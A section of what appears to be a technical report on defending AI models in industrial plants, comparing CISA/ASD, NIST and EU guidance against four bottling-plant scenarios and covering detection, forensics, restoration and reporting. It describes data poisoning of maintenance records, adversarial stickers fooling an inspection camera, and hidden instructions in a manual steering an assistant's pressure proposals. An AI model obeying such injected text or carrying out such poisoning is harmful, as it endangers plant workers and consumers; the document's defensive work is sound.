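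A model can also place more demands on the safety system than that system's designers expected. If manipulated proposals pushed the pressure past 6.0 bar twice a year, a shut-off that fails on one demand in 100 would allow an average of one accident every 50 years. A PLC limit on setpoints would prevent most of those demands.

Many safety systems aren't hard-wired, and attackers have targeted programmable ones, for example with the Triton malware. An operator who relies on a safety shut-off should therefore check that it has its own sensor and that nobody can reprogram it over the network.

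## Official guidance and legal duties for operators and suppliers

Often only the supplier knows whether a newly delivered pasteuriser controller contains a learned model. Government agencies have started to advise operators on what to ask suppliers and how to respond when somebody manipulates a model, and EU law makes some of this a duty. The bottling plant needs help with five tasks: finding out whether a product contains a model, detecting manipulation, investigating it, restoring a trusted version and reporting the incident.

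### Ten risks in the joint guidance

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary. Cybersecurity is one of ten risks in its overview table. The others are poor data, drift, lack of explainability, false alarms that overload staff, regulatory compliance, dependence on AI, interoperability, complexity and unreliability.

The table's cybersecurity row gives prompt injection as its only example of an AI-specific attack. Data poisoning and "adversarial inputs" appear later, in the advice on protecting data and on threat models. A reader who used the table as a checklist would therefore find only prompt injection, an attack on AI assistants.

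Giving security one row in ten may be about right, since drift and false alarms are probably more common than attacks. But several of the other rows describe what operators would see during an attack. If a bearing fails without a warning, an engineer may well consult the drift row, which refers to a section advising operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. If an attacker has poisoned that data, retraining on it completes the attack. The same section also recommends adding data poisoning to threat models, but the drift row doesn't suggest checking for poisoning before retraining.

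The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The plant's assistant comes close to making such decisions when it proposes carbonator pressures, even though a person approves them.

For threat modelling, the guidance gives the example of combining ATT&CK for Enterprise with ATLAS. This pairing is odd for a document about plants because it omits ATT&CK's ICS matrix. In the detector case, an analyst who followed the example would find evasion in ATLAS but miss the ICS entry for changing a controller's parameters, which is how the attacker cools the pasteuriser. The pairing is only an example, and a team can easily add the ICS matrix.

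The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit IT, but they also recommend three documents from ETSI, a European standards body. One, TS 104 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general. It lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. An operator would have to work out how the requirements apply to a model that controls physical equipment, such as a reject arm.

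### Data flows, approval and fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no lasting connection into the OT network. Where data must cross to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that keeps an audit record.

In the maintenance case, this would stop an intruder who took over the model's server from reaching the compressor. It wouldn't stop the poisoning, because the historian would send out the false records with the genuine ones. The advice would make more difference in the assistant case. At the bottling plant, a server forwards accepted setpoints to the PLC, which is the kind of inbound path the agencies want to avoid. Without it, a control-room operator would have to type 5.5 bar into an HMI, which is slower but gives the operator another chance to notice that something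 is wrong.

For systems that only advise, the agencies suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone sees it. A person can approve a pressure change that happens a few times a week, but not every result from the inspection model, which checks almost three bottles a second on a line that fills 10,000 an hour.

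For fast systems, the more relevant advice is for operators to set thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual work, such as when the model's performance drops too far. This works against attacks that visibly degrade a model, but the glass supplier's attack may not show up in the figures staff usually watch. If a bad batch adds 200 cracked bottles to the usual defects and the stickers get all 200 past inspection, the line rejects as many bottles as on any other day.

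### NIST's unfinished documents

NIST is working on several documents that could fill the gap between AI standards and plants. The best known among plant engineers is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), which replaced an edition from 2015. For the next revision, NIST has proposed new or expanded guidance on technologies including AI and machine learning, digital twins, 5G and cloud computing, but it has not named any class of attack in the proposal.

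NIST also wants to move the guide's appendix on threats and incidents to a web resource that it can keep up to date. This may help the bottling plant more, because the last two editions came out eight years apart, and an attack class discovered just after publication could otherwise take a long time to reach operators who rely on the guide.

The second document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It gives each of the framework's outcomes a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3, and adds advice for AI where ordinary practice isn't enough. It mentions data poisoning and adversarial inputs. It covers only cybersecurity, so it leaves out most of what a safety engineer would want to know.

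The profile's entry on monitoring the physical environment shows that general guidance can miss a risk to a plant. For organisations securing their own AI, Megas and colleagues give this outcome the lowest priority and advise only standard practices, which means watching doors, visitors and equipment rooms. That is reasonable for a model in a data centre, but in the inspection case the attack arrives through the physical environment, on a bottle the plant has ordered.

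NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. The project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses the government's new term "super intelligence" and still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The third project is the most promising for the maintenance case. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to a particular use, and NIST (2026) issued an outline of one for predictive AI in January. Its two worked examples are screening job applicants and predictive maintenance, in which a model analyses sensor data, predicts failures and creates work orders. To develop the overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its AI taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors the rest to the use.

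The "least privilege" control in the general catalogue, for example, limits users, and software acting on their behalf, to the access they need. The outline applies this to AI by suggesting, for instance, that a training pipeline have its own identity and access only to specific datasets. In the maintenance case, the principle would again mean removing the contractor's write access to the historian.

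Another NIST control is to deploy a model only if it meets quality metrics, which can include resistance to known types of attack. After each monthly retraining, the plant's engineers could feed the new model stored readings from a bearing they know was worn. If an earlier version warned at 4.4 mm/s and the new one doesn't, they shouldn't deploy it until they can explain the change. The contractor must not be able to edit the stored readings, or the test could be poisoned too.

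In the outline, one monitoring control is meant to detect poisoning and evasion, but the only attack code listed beside it is for model extraction. If the finished overlay keeps this mismatch, an operator who searches it for the evasion code will miss the control.

The outline also assumes that an organisation has already implemented the controls in NIST's catalogue for systems of "moderate" impact. A small plant may never have used the catalogue, and a plant with a large ammonia system might need the stricter controls for high-impact systems. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and may change it.

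NIST is also behind schedule. It planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The page for the project, now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October and lists nothing newer than the January outline. The volumes on generative AI and agents, which would cover the assistant case, come later in the series. NIST hopes to finish all of them in 2027 if it has the resources.

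### Attack classes in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (which the Act defines as manipulation of pre-trained components), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a lawyer could argue that a hidden instruction counts as evasion, because the Act describes evasion as an input designed to make the model err.

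The article lets the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, choose the measures. It applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but drinks factories aren't included. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside assessment. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the critical infrastructure group and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products group.

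Recital 55, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Suppose a waterworks used an anomaly detector like the bottling plant's. If the supplier sold it only to find intruders, it would not be high-risk, and Article 15 would not require the supplier to protect it against evasion. The same software could be high-risk if the supplier sold it to warn of dangerous water pressure, since the recital gives pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

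The exclusion makes some sense, because a failed intrusion detector doesn't directly injure anyone. In the detector case, however, the plant relies on one model for both security and safety. A cyberattack that lowers the temperature through a PLC can leave a drink that ferments and bursts its bottle. Which rules apply would depend on how the supplier describes the product, so an operator should check that the description matches how the plant uses it.

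Two other EU laws apply to products with or without AI. The first, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, including industrial controllers and much of the software that runs on them. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027 and fall on manufacturers, who must assess their products' cybersecurity risks and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

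The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses safety engineers' concerns more directly. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement is based on the hazard, so it suits an attack that injures someone without breaking into a system. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Whether that includes a model that engineers retrain offline once a month is debatable.

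### Grading the documents on the four cases

The table gives the attack classes in four of these documents and the grade for each test case.

| Document | Attack classes named | Inspection | Maintenance | Detector | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint guidance | Prompt injection, data poisoning, adversarial inputs | Direct | Direct | Partial | Direct |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Data poisoning, adversarial inputs | Direct | Direct | Partial | Partial or direct |
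| Predictive AI overlay (outline) | Poisoning, evasion, extraction | Direct | Direct | Partial | None yet |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The joint guidance only just counts as a direct match for the inspection case, because it mentions adversarial inputs once, as something to add to a threat model, and its countermeasures of monitoring, adversarial testing and checking results with other sensors are general. The detector case is again the hardest to place, because the temperature readings are accurate. However, the guidance recommends safe operating limits for OT devices, which would catch the cold pasteuriser regardless of the detector's output.

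In the assistant case, the Cyber AI Profile's grade depends on whether "adversarial inputs" includes instructions hidden in a manual. Article 15 gets partial matches because it requires measures without describing any, and it applies only to high-risk systems.

### Knowing that a product contains a model

An operator can't protect a model it doesn't know about. Megas and colleagues warn that inventories are hard to keep current because suppliers increasingly build AI into existing systems, and that an embedded model may be difficult to identify in a purchased product.

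CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to list their AI components and the other components that rely on them, which are easy to overlook. For the inspection model, these would include the PLC that controls the reject arm, and for the maintenance model, the engineers' schedule for replacing bearings. This second group is nearly the same as the PLCs and people acting on a model's output, which ATT&CK and ATLAS do not prompt operators to list.

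The agencies suggest that operators use contracts to obtain the rest of the information. Suppliers should disclose the AI features of their products, where the models run and what data leave the plant. They should also specify when the operator can switch off an AI feature and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. A plant that buys one pasteuriser every 15 years has little bargaining power, so it should ask before signing the order.

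The agencies also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. They note that the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software. Such a list might include a machine-learning library, which is a good sign that the product contains a model, without identifying the model or its training data. The G7's cybersecurity group has discussed additional entries for AI.

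Megas and colleagues argue that organisations should take the data supply chain as seriously as the software supply chain. For the inspection model, this would mean learning who supplied the training photographs and who labelled them. A supplier that regards the photographs as a trade secret could still disclose which kinds of glass and lighting they cover. The plant would learn more about the model's likely weaknesses from this than from the name of a software library.

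The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to compile a software bill of materials (SBOM) covering at least the top-level components of a product. They won't have to publish the SBOM, so an operator that wants to see it will still need a clause in the contract.

### Detecting manipulation

Megas and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs and outputs of AI systems for signs of attack. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a more detailed example for a predictive maintenance system. It has a dashboard, a log, read-only access to plant data, regular adversarial testing and a statistical check for outliers in the downtime the model predicts.

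The statistical check would probably miss the attack in the maintenance case. The poisoned compressor model would keep predicting normal operation, as it had in previous months, so the missing warning would not register as an outlier. The check is still worthwhile because it would catch clumsy tampering or a broken sensor.

The agencies also want staff to practise checking AI outputs with alternative sensors and their own senses, which fits this case better. Vibration readings are one of their examples. A technician who measures the compressor's vibration with a portable meter once a week gets a reading that doesn't depend on the historian or the model. The plant would have to protect this routine, because such rounds look like a waste of time once the model has seemed reliable for a year. The agencies also warn that people lose manual skills when they rely on AI.

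Random sampling can do the same for the inspection model. Suppose 1% of the bottles that pass inspection in one delivery are cracked. If staff test 300 randomly chosen passed bottles for leaks, the chance that none of them is cracked is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. The test would reveal the bad delivery about 95% of the time, provided it finds every crack, but it would almost certainly miss sabotage that requires only one cracked bottle.

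The agencies also tell operators to compare the numbers of false and true alarms, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter checks documents for hidden instructions before the assistant reads them. It catches 90% of altered documents and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. If ten of 10,000 documents are altered, the filter catches nine of them and flags about 100 unaltered ones, so only about one alert in 12 is real, though staff could cope with 109 alerts in a year.

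The monitoring advice warrants some caution because the contributors to the joint guidance include Darktrace, Nozomi Networks, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security monitoring. The portable meter and the leak test are much cheaper than a monitoring platform and probably more effective against these two attacks.

### Investigating an incident

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The assistant's log would then contain the page from the supplier's manual, including the hidden line, and the inspection model's log would contain a photograph of the sticker.

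Keeping the records takes planning because, at 10,000 bottles an hour and half a megabyte per photograph, the inspection camera produces 5 gigabytes an hour, or about 44 terabytes in a year of continuous operation. A bottle may burst long after it leaves the factory, so the plant should keep every photograph for at least as long as the drink normally takes to sell, even if that is more than a month. After that, it could keep a random sample.

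The agencies also want logs to distinguish an AI system from human users and ordinary machines. Megas and colleagues similarly recommend separating network traffic into categories for people, conventional software, AI systems and outside sources. If the plant let an agent change setpoints itself, the logs would show which changes the agent made.

It helps less with the current assistant. When a control-room operator accepts the assistant's proposal of 5.5 bar, the PLC correctly logs the change under that person's name. An investigator who saw only this entry would blame the operator. The plant therefore needs to store the proposal, the documents it was based on and the approval under one reference number. It should also record the model version, since the same question may get a different answer after an update.

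The important evidence of poisoning dates from before the incident. Megas and colleagues advise tracking where training data came from and how it was transformed, because unexpected modifications can indicate poisoning. If the plant saves a copy of each month's training set with a record of who wrote each entry, an investigator can compare the copies to find the month in which the contractor's records first appear. If it keeps only the current version of the historian, the false records look the same as the genuine ones.

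### Restoring a trusted version

Restoring a backup, the usual remedy for damaged software, may not fix a learned model. Megas and colleagues point out that an earlier version may have the same weakness, for example to adversarial inputs, and that building a resistant replacement can be difficult. In the inspection case, last year's model may fail on the same sticker. The plant would then have to use the leak test or manual inspection while the supplier retrained the model on photographs of bottles with stickers.

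Restoring a backup is the right remedy for poisoning if the plant can identify a clean one. Suppose engineers have saved the last 12 monthly versions of the compressor model and know that poisoning, once it begins, affects every later version. They can test a version from the middle of the series with readings from a worn bearing, then repeat the test on the earlier half if it fails or the later half if it passes. Four tests are enough to find the last version that passes.

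That version may still not be clean. In the earlier compressor example, the attacker wanted to raise the warning threshold from 4.0 to 4.4 mm/s. A version with a threshold of 4.3 would still warn about a bearing vibrating at 4.4 and pass the test, although the contractor had already raised the threshold most of the way. Engineers should therefore compare thresholds as well as test results, and retrain from the last dataset they checked against an independent record.

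NIST's overlay outline suggests that an organisation's record of approved configurations should cover the model, its software libraries and its data pipeline. With such a record, engineers could more easily rebuild a given month's model from its original components instead of trusting a saved file.

In the other two cases, the anomaly detector and the assistant's language model are unchanged, so neither needs restoring. In the detector's case, the damage is in the pasteuriser's PLC. To fix the assistant, the plant has to remove the altered manual, along with any copies and any notes the assistant has made from it.

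Production may have to continue during all of this. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to include AI failures in their incident plans and to decide in advance how to bypass or replace each AI system. The bottling plant could run for weeks without its assistant or maintenance model. Without the inspection model, it would have to slow or stop the line, so its fallback is the one to rehearse first.

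### Reporting to suppliers and authorities

The joint guidance imposes no duty to report, but it refers operators to a CISA playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. It also goes further than ordinary practice by asking suppliers to tell their customers about both vulnerabilities and any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For example, if the assistant's supplier learned from another factory that hidden text can change pressure proposals, the bottling plant's operator would want to know, even though the software contains no flaw that a patch could fix.

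Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. A sticker attack may not trigger this duty, because the manufacturer could argue that all image models can be fooled to some degree and that the camera has no specific vulnerability. A backdoor in the model file would be a much clearer case.

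Operators have their own duties under the NIS2 Directive, which covers utilities and many medium-sized and large food producers. They must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. The directive defines an incident by its effect on data or on the services of network and information systems. The false compressor records clearly meet that definition, but the cracked bottle may not, because the camera's data are accurate. If the bottle burst in the filler, the operator would probably still have duties under workplace safety law.

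The AI Act adds a reporting route for high-risk systems. Their providers have to report serious incidents, and an operator that discovers one has to inform the provider first. The provider sees only what the operator sends. A message such as "Bearing failed, no warning" sounds like a complaint about accuracy, and the provider may well recommend retraining the model on the plant's latest data. The message should therefore include any false records found in the training data, the account that wrote them and the date of the first retraining that used them.
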